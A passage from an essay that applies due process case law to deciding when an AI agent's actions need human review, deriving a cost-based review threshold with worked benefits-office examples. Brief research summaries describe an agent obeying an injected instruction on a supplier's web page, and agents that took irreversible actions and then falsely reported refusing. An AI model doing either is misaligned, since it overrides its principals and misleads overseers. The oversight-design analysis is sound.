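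The Michigan Supreme Court had already considered the same question of timing in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019). State law gave the people MiDAS had accused six months to file a claim, and a lower court had ruled that this period began with the agency's notice. The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that the deprivation occurs when the state seizes a refund or garnishes wages, since a notice only announces what the state intends to do. The later start date helped some of the accused. Bauserman had sued nine months after his notice but only three months after losing his refunds, so he was in time. Karl Williams, whose wages the state had begun to garnish by May 2014, was too late. The ruling also explains why the cutoff date in the later settlement fell exactly six months before Bauserman sued.

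Batchelder's view would have allowed Cahoo's claim to go to a jury, but she wrote that the time limit for suing would start when a person received the determination. Under Michigan's six-month limit, that rule would have barred Bauserman's claim. An early date gives people a right to more procedure before the agency decides, but their time to sue can run out before they have lost any money.

Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. Unlike in MiDAS, the calculated number was itself the limit on what a person could spend on care, so it had an immediate effect. The state argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a summary of the appeal. The Ninth Circuit still upheld an order barring the state from reducing budgets without proper notice.

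### An agent that only flags or scores

Suppose the benefits office has its agent give every case a fraud score and pass the high scores to a caseworker. On Sutton's reasoning, the score takes nothing from the recipient, so the office owes no notice or hearing until it is about to pause a payment or collect a debt. This supports a common design in which an agent searches and ranks freely and a person reviews the later step that affects someone. The design would also save a lot of staff time, because most scored cases will never lead to any action.

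The argument holds only if the score has no effect of its own. Kristen Mendyk learned she owed more than $32,000 when she tried to claim unemployment benefits again. If an agent's flag automatically blocks a person's next application, the office has in practice already made a decision about that person. The same is true if a score puts a debt on someone's credit report, even if a court would say the legal deprivation comes later.

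The problem is harder when the office treats an unanswered letter as an admission, because the agent's score may then be the last assessment of the facts. A caseworker who later approves the seizure of a tax refund might confirm that the amount, address and deadline are correct without asking whether the person committed fraud. Designers should therefore put human review at the last step where the evidence is weighed, or let the later reviewer reopen the finding.

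The time between the score and the loss also helps only people who know about the score. Sutton acknowledged that the plaintiffs' argument about returned mail was stronger than most of their others. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the Supreme Court required the government to take reasonable further steps when a notice of a tax sale came back undelivered. The argument failed in *Cahoo* because nobody presented evidence that the two managers were responsible for how the agency delivered its notices. An office that lets an agent send notices could, at almost no cost, have it stop the process whenever a letter comes back.

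### What Bauserman established in 2022

Bauserman's case returned to the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022 on a different question, whether people could sue the state for damages when it violated the state constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court ruled four to three that they could, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. Justice Megan Cavanagh reasoned that the ordinary appeals under Michigan's unemployment law were inadequate because the plaintiffs were objecting to the use of MiDAS to take property without due process, not asking for another review of a benefits decision.

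The court assumed the allegations were true and held that people who proved them could recover damages. It did not find that MiDAS had violated due process, and it did not weigh the *Mathews* factors. In dissent, Justice David Viviano, joined by Justice Brian Zahra, argued that only the legislature could create a right to sue for damages. Justice Elizabeth Clement, also dissenting, would have kept an older test under which the plaintiffs would have lost. None of the dissenters defended the system. The state later settled, so the class never had to prove its case at trial.

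The ruling matters for the choice between prior and later review because the claims of Bauserman and Teddy Broe, another plaintiff, continued even though the agency had already returned everything it took from them. In *Mathews*, the prospect of back pay was a reason to accept a later hearing. An agency that plans to act first and refund its mistakes should consider that it may owe more than it took, at least in states that permit such lawsuits.

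### Decisions nobody could check

The Michigan plaintiffs complained mainly that they had not known about the accusation, whereas teachers in Houston knew their scores but could not find out whether the scores were correct. From the 2011–12 school year to 2015–16, the Houston school district based a significant part of each teacher's evaluation on a value-added score, which uses students' test results to estimate how much the teacher contributed to their learning. The district could dismiss teachers based on their evaluations and, according to Courthouse News Service, had announced a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

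SAS Institute, a software company that the MiDAS plaintiffs also sued, produced the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how the company calculated a score or check its accuracy. The teachers relied on earlier Fifth Circuit decisions and Texas law, which entitled them to hear the evidence for a dismissal in enough detail to show that the dismissal was a mistake.

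In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described the use of private algorithms to dismiss public school teachers as a new question in his circuit. He thought the secrecy of SAS, the company behind the algorithm, was understandable but saw a conflict with the teachers' right to due process, and he let their procedural claims go forward. He did not think SAS had to give up its secrets. If the school district could not use the algorithm's scores without violating due process, the remedy was to change its policy. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not test.

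The teachers' complaint was that a wrong score looked the same as a right one, so Smith did not need to know how often the scores were wrong. A principal asked to approve a dismissal would have had the same difficulty, because he could have compared the score with what he had seen in the classroom but could not have checked the calculation. This is a serious problem for AI agents built on language models, whose reasoning is hard to inspect even when the vendor keeps nothing secret. An agency can still record which documents the agent used and which facts it relied on, and the person affected can dispute those.

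Judge B. Lynn Winmill went further in the Idaho case, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans with Developmental Disabilities*. The first plaintiff, K.W., was a 30-year-old man whom evaluators had assessed as functioning at the level of a 15-month-old. According to the *Class action complaint*, the state had cut some budgets by as much as 42 percent without explanation and called its methods secret. In 2016 Winmill ruled that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered substantial additional safeguards. Because he was concerned with the reliability of the formula as well as the state's explanations, his decision comes closest of these rulings to a judgment about accuracy.

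The remedy has been slow. In 2016, the court approved a settlement that required Idaho to develop a new system and involve participants and their families. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, which gives the winning side's account, the state still had no fair replacement when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. An agency that discovers a bad formula only after being sued may spend years repairing it.

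Arkansas lost a similar dispute under the law governing how agencies make rules, not under *Mathews*. The state had begun using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed, and many people's hours fell sharply. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued, because the department had probably failed to tell the public properly that it was adopting the new method. Public notice lets experts and affected people examine a formula before the agency uses it to decide any cases, which a hearing for one recipient cannot do.

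### People can fail at the same task

Replacing software with employees does not guarantee a fair process. Missouri required people applying for food stamps to complete an interview, but its call center was understaffed. Some applicants spent hours on hold or could not get through, and the state denied their applications because they had not been interviewed. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a federal judge ruled that the state was breaking federal law.

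People who received notices from Michigan's automated system also had trouble reaching staff. The notices gave a telephone number for questions, but Batchelder wrote that the state auditor found the agency left more than 90 percent of calls to that number unanswered. The right to contest a decision depends on staff having time to hear the dispute, so an agency that saves money by using an AI agent for first decisions may need to spend some of the savings on that staff.

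Due process usually does not apply to a private company's decisions, but the company's own promises may bind it. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025), patients' families alleged that the insurer had used an algorithm to cut off care for elderly patients. A federal judge in Minnesota let their contract claims continue, partly because the insurer's documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. He did not decide at that stage whether the company had broken that promise.

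### Prior review and error limits

None of these rulings required a person to approve every automated decision before it took effect. The due process cases were about notice that reaches people, reasons specific enough to answer, and a real chance to contest the decision, generally before the loss. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that MiDAS's forms did not adequately inform people of the fraud accusations. The appeals court later gave the two managers immunity.

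Cahoo argued that state and federal laws required agency employees to examine claims, and that the managers should therefore have known that fully automatic findings were illegal. Sutton did not decide whether she was right, because by then the appeal concerned only the questionnaires and notices, and the trial judge had not held either manager responsible for the automatic findings. The appeal did not settle whether software may make such a finding with no employee involved, which is the question most relevant to AI agents.

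Prior review can also protect people who never respond to a notice and so never get a hearing. According to a federal investigation that Batchelder cited, most of MiDAS's automatic fraud findings resulted from people not responding. A caseworker who had to approve each finding could have noticed that the file contained no evidence of intent, even without a response. Better notice would have led more people to respond, but some would still have moved, missed the letter or failed to understand it.

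The courts did not set a numerical limit on errors either. In Clay, the court found an alleged error rate of 93 percent plainly too high but did not say what rate would have been low enough. In Smith, the court let the teachers' claims proceed without any error rate. A benefits office whose agent is wrong in 5 percent of cases could not learn from these opinions whether a caseworker must check the agent's decisions first.

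## How can the test be turned into a rule for sending an action to a person?

In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, Chief Judge Richard Posner (1997) of the Seventh Circuit put figures into the balancing test to decide whether police officers had to attend hearings over parking tickets. The later rulings on automated decisions did not use figures. With a few more terms, Posner's calculation becomes a rule for deciding when an AI agent's action should wait for human review.

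### Two hours of police time against $1.38

In 1990 Chicago made parking violations a civil matter. A driver who contested a ticket in person appeared before a private lawyer whom the city hired part-time, and the ticket was the city's evidence. Drivers brought a class action, arguing among other things that due process entitled them to question the officer who had written the ticket.

Posner first estimated what the city would lose by requiring the officer who wrote a parking ticket to attend the hearing. Chicago issued 4 million tickets a year. Drivers contested 5 percent of them, a third in person, which led to about 67,000 hearings. He supposed that the requirement would double the number of hearings, because drivers would hope the officer failed to show up, and that officers would attend half the time. If each appearance took two hours, the city would lose 134,000 police hours a year,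 equal to 67 full-time officers. Some drivers who had parked illegally would also escape a fine because no officer came.

He then estimated the benefit to drivers. Fines ranged from $10 to $100, and he used an average of $55. He assumed that hearings without the officer wrongly went against the driver 5 percent of the time, and that the officer's presence would halve that rate. The average saving was therefore 2.5 percent of $55, or $1.38, which he called "a trivial amount."

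Posner did not put a price on police time, but at the $35 an hour the city paid its hearing officers, two hours of police time would cost $70, about 50 times the saving. He made up the error rates and admitted that his calculations were "inexact, to say the least," but better figures would hardly have changed the result. Even if every contested ticket had been wrong, halving the errors would have saved drivers an average of only $27.50.

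The city's hearing officers could still subpoena the police officer when a case required it. Posner called this a safety valve, and a designer would want something similar for an AI agent, with a simple procedure for most cases and a fuller one for the few that need it. But filing an appeal in court cost $200, twice the largest possible fine, so Posner called that remedy illusory and did not count it in the city's favor. An office that plans to rely on later review should ask whether people can afford to use it.

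### The review threshold

Posner got his $1.38 by multiplying the chance of a wrong decision, the share of those errors that the safeguard would prevent, and the harm each error does. For an agent's action, the same quantities are the chance of error p, the catch rate d, and the harm L.

Review also has drawbacks. Let c be the cost of the reviewer's time and w the loss from delaying the action. The reviewer may also stop a correct action, much as a guilty driver would have gone free if the police officer had not appeared. Let f be the chance that the reviewer stops a correct action, and B the resulting loss.

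If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is p·L. If a person reviews the action first, the office pays for the review, some errors still get through, and the reviewer stops some right actions. The expected loss is then:

c + w + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·B

Review is worthwhile when this total is smaller than p·L. The errors that the reviewer would miss appear on both sides, so they cancel out, which leaves:

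p·d·L > c + w + (1 − p)·f·B

On the left is the harm that review prevents on average, and on the right is what review costs. Solving for p gives the review threshold, the probability of error above which a proposed action goes to a person first:

p* = (c + w + f·B) / (d·L + f·B)

Each term corresponds to part of the due process balancing test.

| Term | Meaning | Factor in the balancing test |
|---|---|---|
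| L | Harm if a wrong action takes effect | Private interest |
| p | Chance that the action is wrong | Risk of erroneous deprivation |
| d | Catch rate | Value of a safeguard |
| f | Chance that the reviewer stops a right action | Value of a safeguard (reduces it) |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's time | Government interest |
| w | Cost of delay | Government interest |
| B | Loss when the reviewer stops a right action | Government interest |

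The last column fits actions that take something away. If an agent proposes to approve a benefit, delays and mistaken refusals hurt the applicant, so w and B belong with the private interest. Justice Black raised this concern in *Goldberg* when he warned that needy people would wait longer for their first payment.

The formula also counts a dollar a recipient loses as equal to a dollar the office spends. *Mathews* does not require this, and a designer who thinks a poor family's losses matter more can raise L.

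### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The benefits office's agent proposes to pause a monthly payment. A wrong pause costs the recipient $2,000, including late fees and the cost of borrowing. Review costs $30 in staff time and $5 in delay. The caseworker catches 60 percent of wrong pauses but also stops 5 percent of right ones, and stopping a right pause costs the office $200. The threshold for review is a probability of error of $45 divided by $1,210, or about 3.7 percent.

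If the agent is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a caseworker should check its proposed pauses before they take effect. Out of 1,000 proposed pauses, 50 would be wrong and the caseworker would stop 30 of them. That would prevent $60,000 of harm at a cost of $44,500, for a net gain of $15,500.

The office can do better if it knows which pauses are doubtful. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 pauses have a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the other 200 have a 21 percent chance, so the average is still 5 percent. If the caseworker reviews only the 200 doubtful ones, the office prevents about 25 wrong pauses instead of 30, but the cost falls to about $8,600 and the net gain rises to roughly $42,000.

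But the savings and the losses fall on different people. The office saves about $36,000, while about five more recipients lose $2,000 each. The office could pay those five in full and still save money, but only if it finds out who they are.

The threshold drops as the harm grows. For a clawback that would cost a family $8,000, it is about 0.9 percent. For a reminder that would do $20 of harm if it were wrong, it is above 100 percent, because even if the reminder were certain to be wrong, the caseworker would prevent an average of $12 of harm at a cost of at least $35. With these costs and this catch rate, review is not worthwhile for any action that would do less than about $58 of harm.

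A real office would have to estimate L, p and d from evidence, and each is hard to measure. People who disagree can at least use the formula to see which estimate they dispute.

### Leaving the threshold to the agent

If the reviewer never makes a mistake and delay does no harm, the threshold is c divided by L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove this simpler version in *Act or Escalate?*, showing that an agent with accurate confidence estimates should hand a decision to a human whenever its confidence falls below 1 minus the ratio of the labor cost to the error cost. In the worked example, their rule would send the caseworker every pause with more than a 1.5 percent chance of error, which is too many for a caseworker who misses 40 percent of the errors.

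They also tested whether language models follow such a rule unprompted. The eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple prediction would be, then asked it either to act on its own answer or to escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases. This threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

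Stating the costs helped only some of the models. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told a small Qwen model that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, it made the right choice 64 percent of the time, barely better than before. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 79 percent. After training on worked cost calculations, the model was almost always right, as long as the prompt stated the accuracy.

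More capable models have since appeared and may do better. An office doesn't need to test whether they do, because ordinary software can compare an estimated error rate with a fixed threshold. The agent, or a separate checking system, only has to supply the estimate.

### Why a poor reviewer argues for less review

If the caseworker catches only 10 percent of wrong pauses, the threshold in the worked example rises from 3.7 to about 21 percent. The office would then send fewer pauses for review, and recipients would lose a safeguard because it was weak, which seems backwards.

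The arithmetic is right that this caseworker's review is not worth its cost, since the caseworker costs as much as the better one and prevents a sixth as much harm. But the formula compares only two options, acting at once and acting after this caseworker's review. The office could also leave the payment alone, so the result does not show that the agent should go ahead. The table gives the expected cost of each option for a pause that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

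| Option | Caseworker catches 60% | Caseworker catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at once | $200 | $200 |
| Review first | $124 | $224 |
| Leave the payment running | $180 | $180 |

The office should review the pause if it has the better caseworker and drop the pause if it has the worse one. In the second case, an office that looked only at the threshold would instead let the agent proceed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a general version of this result. They consider an agent that relies on stored information, such as a shipping address it saved 60 days ago. The agent might send routine printed documents to that address without checking it, but confirm it before shipping something valuable. As the stakes rise, the best choice can move from acting, to checking first, to not acting at all. If the checker makes mistakes, then beyond some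 level of harm, acting is too risky even after a successful check, so checking wastes money. In the worked example, with the better caseworker and a 10 percent chance of error, the office should pause the payment at once if a mistake would cost less than about $730, review first if it would cost between that and about $3,400, and leave the payment alone if it would cost more.

They then built a software gate on this principle and tested it in simulated tool environments, where the checks were automated queries rather than human reviews. When they changed only the size of the possible loss, the gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 16 percent of the medium ones and 63 percent of the high-loss ones. In the main test, it let no harmful action through, but an approved action went ahead in only 44 percent of cases. In a second environment, almost 8 percent of cases ended in a harmful action.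 The gate avoided much of the harm by declining to act, which is acceptable for pausing a payment but would be harmful for an agent that approves benefits.

The office might also find a better safeguard than the caseworker. The Supreme Court allowed for this in *Mathews*, whose second factor covers "additional or substitute" safeguards. Suppose the office could message recipients before each pause to ask whether its records were correct. If this cost $3 plus $20 in delay, caught 40 percent of wrong pauses and mistakenly blocked 5 percent of correct ones, the expected cost would be $152, lower than for every option available with the poor caseworker. Michigan's unemployment agency was in a similar position, since its staff could use the same faulty rules as MiDAS.

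*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software security, argues that people who must approve many actions become complacent and catch a smaller share of errors than they would by auditing a sample of actions from an agent with tight limits on what it can do. The paper recommends more autonomy when an action is reversible, when someone has measured an independent check on the agent, or when the decision must be made before a competent review could finish.

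If an office sets a reliability target instead of minimizing cost, a worse reviewer leads to more review, not less. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, reports such a calculation. When the assumed success rate for human review fell from 90 to 80 percent, the average share of cases that had to go to a person rose by 23 percentage points, to 76 percent. In 311 of the 496 policies it examined, a person had to handle every case, so the company would not really have been using the agent. A target protects people from a cost calculation that allows too many errors, but it can be impossible to meet if the reviewer is weak enough.

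### When more review lowers the catch rate

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but it may fall as the office sends a reviewer more work. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this for AI coding agents. He labeled 125 proposed actions by risk, most of them deliberately difficult, and had a language model score each one. The penalty for letting through an action that should have been blocked was 50 times the penalty for asking a person unnecessarily. When the reviewer never tired, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person.

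Turan then assumed that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for a certain number of actions and becomes less reliable with each one after that, until reliability falls to 20 percent. When that number was 25, the safest policy sent 64 percent of actions to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. When the number was 50, the safest policy sent 72 percent of actions to the reviewer.

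These figures come from an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of people, and the failure rates are high because the cases were chosen to be hard. The simulation still shows a problem with using the formula carelessly. A lower threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, which may reduce the catch rate d, and a smaller d raises the threshold again. The office should therefore set the threshold using the catch rate it expects at the workload that threshold would create.

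If more actions exceed the threshold than caseworkers can review carefully, the office can rank them by expected net savings and start at the top. This has the same effect as raising c, because each review takes time from another case. The ranking also shows what an extra caseworker would be worth.

### Errors that spread

The formula considers each action separately, but an agent can repeat one mistake many times before anyone notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. Because each order is small, the formula might not send any of them to human review.

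They propose a simple model of this problem. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c_r the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action if errors do not spread. A further number, β, measures how much errors spread as the share of unreviewed actions grows. The expected cost per action is:

T(a) = c_r·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a)

The first part, the cost of review, falls steadily as the agent gets more autonomy. The second part, the harm, rises faster and faster. The total is lowest where one more unreviewed action adds as much harm as it saves in review, which is where −c_r + h + 2βh·a equals zero. That gives:

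a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

This solution applies only if β is greater than zero, since otherwise the office should review either everything or nothing. The harm h must also be less than the cost of review c_r, or leaving even the first action unreviewed would do more harm than it saves in review costs. The solution cannot exceed 1, so if c_r is more than h·(1 + 2β), the office should review nothing. However, Darapaneni and colleagues write that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors spread.

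With β at 1.5, an agent whose expected harm is 80 percent of the cost of review should take about 8 percent of its actions without review. For an agent whose expected harm is 30 percent of that cost, the share is 78 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the second agent's harm as "a third" of the review cost, but an exact third would give 67 percent, so the share is sensitive to small changes in this ratio.

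It is even more sensitive to β. In the worked example, pauses with a 1 percent chance of being wrong have an expected harm of $20 each, and reviewing one costs $35 including delay. If errors do not spread, the agent should make all of these pauses without review. It should make 75 percent of them alone if β is 0.5, and only 25 percent if β is 1.5. Darapaneni and colleagues say nobody has estimated these quantities for a real system. They also assume that a reviewed action does no harm, which requires a perfect reviewer.

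*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more general model. The best level of automation falls when failures are more likely or more severe, or when automation makes failures more likely to cause harm. The proof assumes that harm rises at a steady or increasing rate as automation grows. If the first few unreviewed actions do most of the damage, this assumption fails and the model's solution may not be the best one.

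The models are too uncertain to set the share of actions an office reviews, but they show that finding one bad order can prevent all the later ones, a benefit the threshold formula omits. If a manager reviews one order in ten at random and catches 60 percent of the errors in those orders, the chance of catching at least one of forty bad orders is about 92 percent. An office should therefore check a random sample of the actions that fall below its threshold, especially when they rely on the same instructions or data.

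### Simpler escalation rules

Designers of AI agents often use rules that need fewer numbers. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) gives a rule under which the agent asks a person if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the amount it may spend on its own. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, common triggers for human review include low confidence, irreversible operations and sensitive data.

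*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. Designers build the lists of forbidden and low-risk actions by asking whether someone could undo an action and how much damage it could do. Blocking an action corresponds to leaving the payment alone in the worked example. Roitman's rule does not include this option.

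The threshold formula multiplies the chance of error by the harm, whereas under Roitman's rule any one trigger is enough to send an action to a person, so the two can disagree. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that it should pause a $400 payment. The office requires 90 percent confidence, lets the agent handle amounts up to $500, and regards a pause as reversible because it can issue back pay. None of the triggers applies, so the agent pauses the payment. Under the formula, the 5 percent chance of error is above the 3.7 percent threshold, so the pause goes to a caseworker. The results differ because a family that misses its rent can lose much more than $400. Roitman's rule can also require review where the formula would not. Nobody can unsend an email, so a strict reading of the irreversibility trigger would send every reminder to a person.

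The simple rules work better when the agent's confidence is wrong. If an agent plans to seize a tax refund it has no right to seize and reports a 0.1 percent chance of error, the formula lets the seizure through. A trigger based on the type of action would still send it to a person. An office can combine the approaches by using the formula to set a separate confidence threshold for each type of action and always sending a short list of serious, hard-to-reverse actions to a person.

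### Whether the rule comes from *Mathews*

No published work appears to apply *Mathews* itself to approving an agent's individual actions. The threshold formula is a reconstruction from Posner's arithmetic and ordinary decision theory.

Several writers have applied the test to other questions about AI. The closest in spirit is *Spectrum AI*, a paper on government use of AI, which takes from *Mathews* the lesson that "process must be tailored to risk" and argues that the same should hold for AI. It therefore opposes an absolute right to opt out of AI review, since human review may also have faults. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) discusses due process and *Mathews* in relation to AI tools that help officials decide individual cases, such as disability benefit claims. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers what procedure the government would owe a developer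 that needs approval for an AI model, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) considers what an AI system with legal rights would be owed before someone shut it down.

A government office could not defend itself in court just by showing that it had followed the formula. Posner acknowledged that cost-benefit analysis of due process was "not to every constitutional scholar's or judge's taste," and he used rough figures to support a conclusion he already thought obvious. The formula also doesn't settle whether the office owes the recipient notice and a chance to respond.

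## How should harm and irreversibility be weighed?

To use the threshold formula, a benefits office has to quantify the harm a wrong action would do. That harm depends on the amount of money involved, but also on how badly the recipient needs it, how long the mistake lasts, and whether paying the money back later repairs the damage. Courts consider the same factors when they assess the private interest in a due process case.

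### Need, waiting time and back pay

The Supreme Court counted only the income that the workers in *Mathews* lost while waiting, because they could win back pay. Justice Powell thought Eldridge's position was similar in that respect to that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, a dismissed federal employee, and a worker with garnished wages. Their need set the welfare recipients apart. Powell added in a footnote that the comparison with garnishment assumes the worker can later recover the wages.

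The length of the wait also mattered. The median wait for reconsideration, the first stage of appeal, was two months, far shorter than the wait for a hearing decision. About three-quarters of successful appeals ended at the first stage, so most people who won got their benefits back fairly quickly.

Even a short loss of something less vital than food money can require some procedure beforehand. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), a company used Florida law to repossess a woman's household goods without telling her first. According to FindLaw, the justices ruled 4–3 that such laws were unconstitutional because even a temporary loss of property generally calls for notice and a chance to be heard. A less serious loss may justify a simpler procedure, but the government must still provide one.

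The figures in Powell's footnotes cast doubt on his assumption that disabled workers could fall back on savings or public assistance. In 1965, the median family of a disabled worker had $940 in cash and other liquid assets. According to Bork's figures at the U.S. Supreme Court argument, workers who won at a hearing in the early 1970s had gone without an average of $1,842. The figures come from different years, but a typical family's savings would have covered only about half of the missing payments. The main federal welfare program for disabled people used the same definition of disability, so workers the agency no longer considered disabled could not turn to it. Powell acknowledged this but thought other aid would be available.

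### What back pay could not restore

Eldridge's lawyer, Donald Earls, told the U.S. Supreme Court that Eldridge could not buy his house back after the foreclosure. Justice Brennan cited the foreclosure in his dissent. He also argued that Congress, by paying disability benefits without a test of need, had presumed that disabled workers needed them, and that judges should not second-guess that presumption.

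There was little evidence that the cut-off caused the foreclosure on the house. When a justice asked whether the trial court had found that it did, Earls could not point to a finding and said the case there had been about procedure. But back pay is an incomplete remedy if such losses happen at all, and Bork's estimate of $147 in lost interest per worker did not include them.

Bork's conclusion could still be right even if his estimate of the harm was much too low. If one in a hundred of the workers who won at a hearing had lost a home, at a cost of $15,000 each beyond the back pay, the average harm would have doubled, but the government's costs would still have been about 60 times as large. On his figures, earlier hearings would have paid for themselves only if the average harm exceeded roughly $18,000 per worker. However, his calculation left out workers who were wrongly cut off and never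 reached a hearing, and nobody knew how many there were.

### A brief check before, a full hearing after

The Cleveland school board dismissed James Loudermill, a school security guard, in 1980 after discovering an old conviction for grand larceny. He had written on his job application that he had no felony convictions. The board sent the dismissal letter without asking him for an explanation. Loudermill later said he had thought the crime was a misdemeanor, which was plausible, since he had received only a fine and a suspended sentence. Richard Donnelly, a school bus mechanic in Parma, Ohio, lost his job for failing an eye examination meant for bus drivers. Education Week (1985) reported that Ohio and 19 other states let dismissed public employees make their case only after they had lost the job.

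In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), Justice Byron White, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, weighed the *Mathews* factors and held that a hearing only after dismissal was too late for a public employee who could be fired only for cause. Before the dismissal, the government must state the charges, explain its evidence and let the employee answer in person or in writing. This step is "an initial check against mistaken decisions", meant only to determine whether there are reasonable grounds for the dismissal. A full hearing can settle the matter afterwards.

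White thought the early check valuable even when nobody disputes the facts. An employer may be free to keep someone it could dismiss, and the employee's only real chance to argue for that usually comes before the dismissal. The check puts little burden on the employer, because the employee keeps working in the meantime. If that would be dangerous, the employer can suspend the employee with pay.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought that an employee who disputes the evidence should be able to question witnesses before wages stop. Loudermill had waited nine months for a decision. Donnelly won his job back without back pay, so his temporary loss of wages became permanent. Marshall also noted that an employer that must keep paying until the final decision has a reason to decide quickly, and loses that reason if the employee goes unpaid in the meantime.

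The benefits office could use the same two stages when its agent proposes to pause a payment. The agent would write to the recipient with the facts it had found, such as the employer and wages, and allow ten days for a reply. A caseworker would read any reply and could decide against the pause even if the agent's facts were right, for instance if the recipient had missed a form while in the hospital. If no reply came, the agent could pause the payment only if it had other evidence, since Michigan's experience shows the danger of treating silence as proof. A full human review would follow. To give itself the incentive Marshall described, the office could resume payments automatically if the review took more than 30 days.

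Waiting costs a benefits office more than it costs a school board, which gets work in return for wages. On a $1,000 monthly payment, ten extra days cost the office about $330 each time the recipient turns out to be ineligible. If 95 percent of the agent's pauses are right, waiting costs an average of more than $310 per pause. If each wrong pause does $2,000 of harm, the average harm is only $100 per pause. An office that considered only these costs would skip the notice, and Bork argued against earlier hearings on similar grounds. But a government office generally has to give notice anyway, and it can avoid most of the cost by starting early. If the agent finds a discrepancy three weeks before the next payment, the recipient can reply before any money is due.

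An agent can also do the equivalent of suspending an employee with pay. If it suspects that someone has hijacked a recipient's account, it can block changes to the bank details and keep paying the existing bank account.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) suggests that even a very simple check can prevent damage. It found that AI agents often undid correct work when falsely accused of a mistake. One remedy was a gate that blocked each deletion or reversal until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or the user confirmed the request a second time. The gate cut a measure of over-correction by about 72 percent, from 41.9 to 11.9. A written instruction to present such evidence first, with no gate, cut it to 13.2, so most of the benefit may come from requiring evidence. The test covered only two models, and the gate protected the agents' work rather than people's income.

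### What "irreversible" can mean

People use "irreversible" for at least three different problems. The system may be unable to undo an action. Undoing the action may not repair the affected person's losses. Or the error may be easy to fix, but nobody notices it or appeals.

These problems do not always occur together. The benefits office cannot unsend an email with the wrong deadline, but a prompt correction may prevent nearly all the harm. It can restart a paused payment with a single database entry, but that won't return the apartment a family lost while the payment was paused. If the agent wrongly deducts $12 a month, the office could stop the deduction and refund every dollar, but the recipient may never notice the error.

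Technical classifications mostly address what the system can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes reversibility classes for agent actions, and *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call. A call scores highest if another tool can exactly reverse it, and lower if the system can only compensate for it and some loss remains. A call that the agent can reverse only under some condition, such as within a cancellation window, counts as reversible while the condition holds and scores zero afterwards. A call also scores zero if it permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system.

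Such a scale is more useful than a yes-or-no label, but it could still rate a paused payment as fully reversible. To correct that rating, a designer would have to record what typically happens to recipients during a pause, which the software's own tools cannot show.

When people don't appeal a decision, it may still be wrong. In *Mathews*, even Eldridge's lawyer assumed that most of the 25,000 people who accepted the end of their benefits had recovered or gone back to work, and a justice suggested that people with strong cases were the ones who appealed. That may have been true of Social Security, but it was badly wrong for Michigan, where nobody had appealed any of the roughly 44,000 fraud findings that the state later reversed.

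AI agents' reports can also hide their errors. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An auditor who read only the final message would miss the error, so the test also checks the log of tool calls. An office that relies on later review should do the same.

### Putting a figure on the harm

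The expected harm of a wrong action depends on what happens before anyone corrects it, how likely a correction is, and what remains afterwards. Let h be the hardship while the person waits, such as late fees and the cost of borrowing. Let r be the lasting damage that a refund cannot repair. Let m be the loss that a correction would restore, mainly the money itself, and let q be the chance that someone corrects the error. A person whose case the office corrects suffers h + r, and a person whose case it never corrects suffers h + r + m. The average is:

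L = h + r + (1 − q)·m

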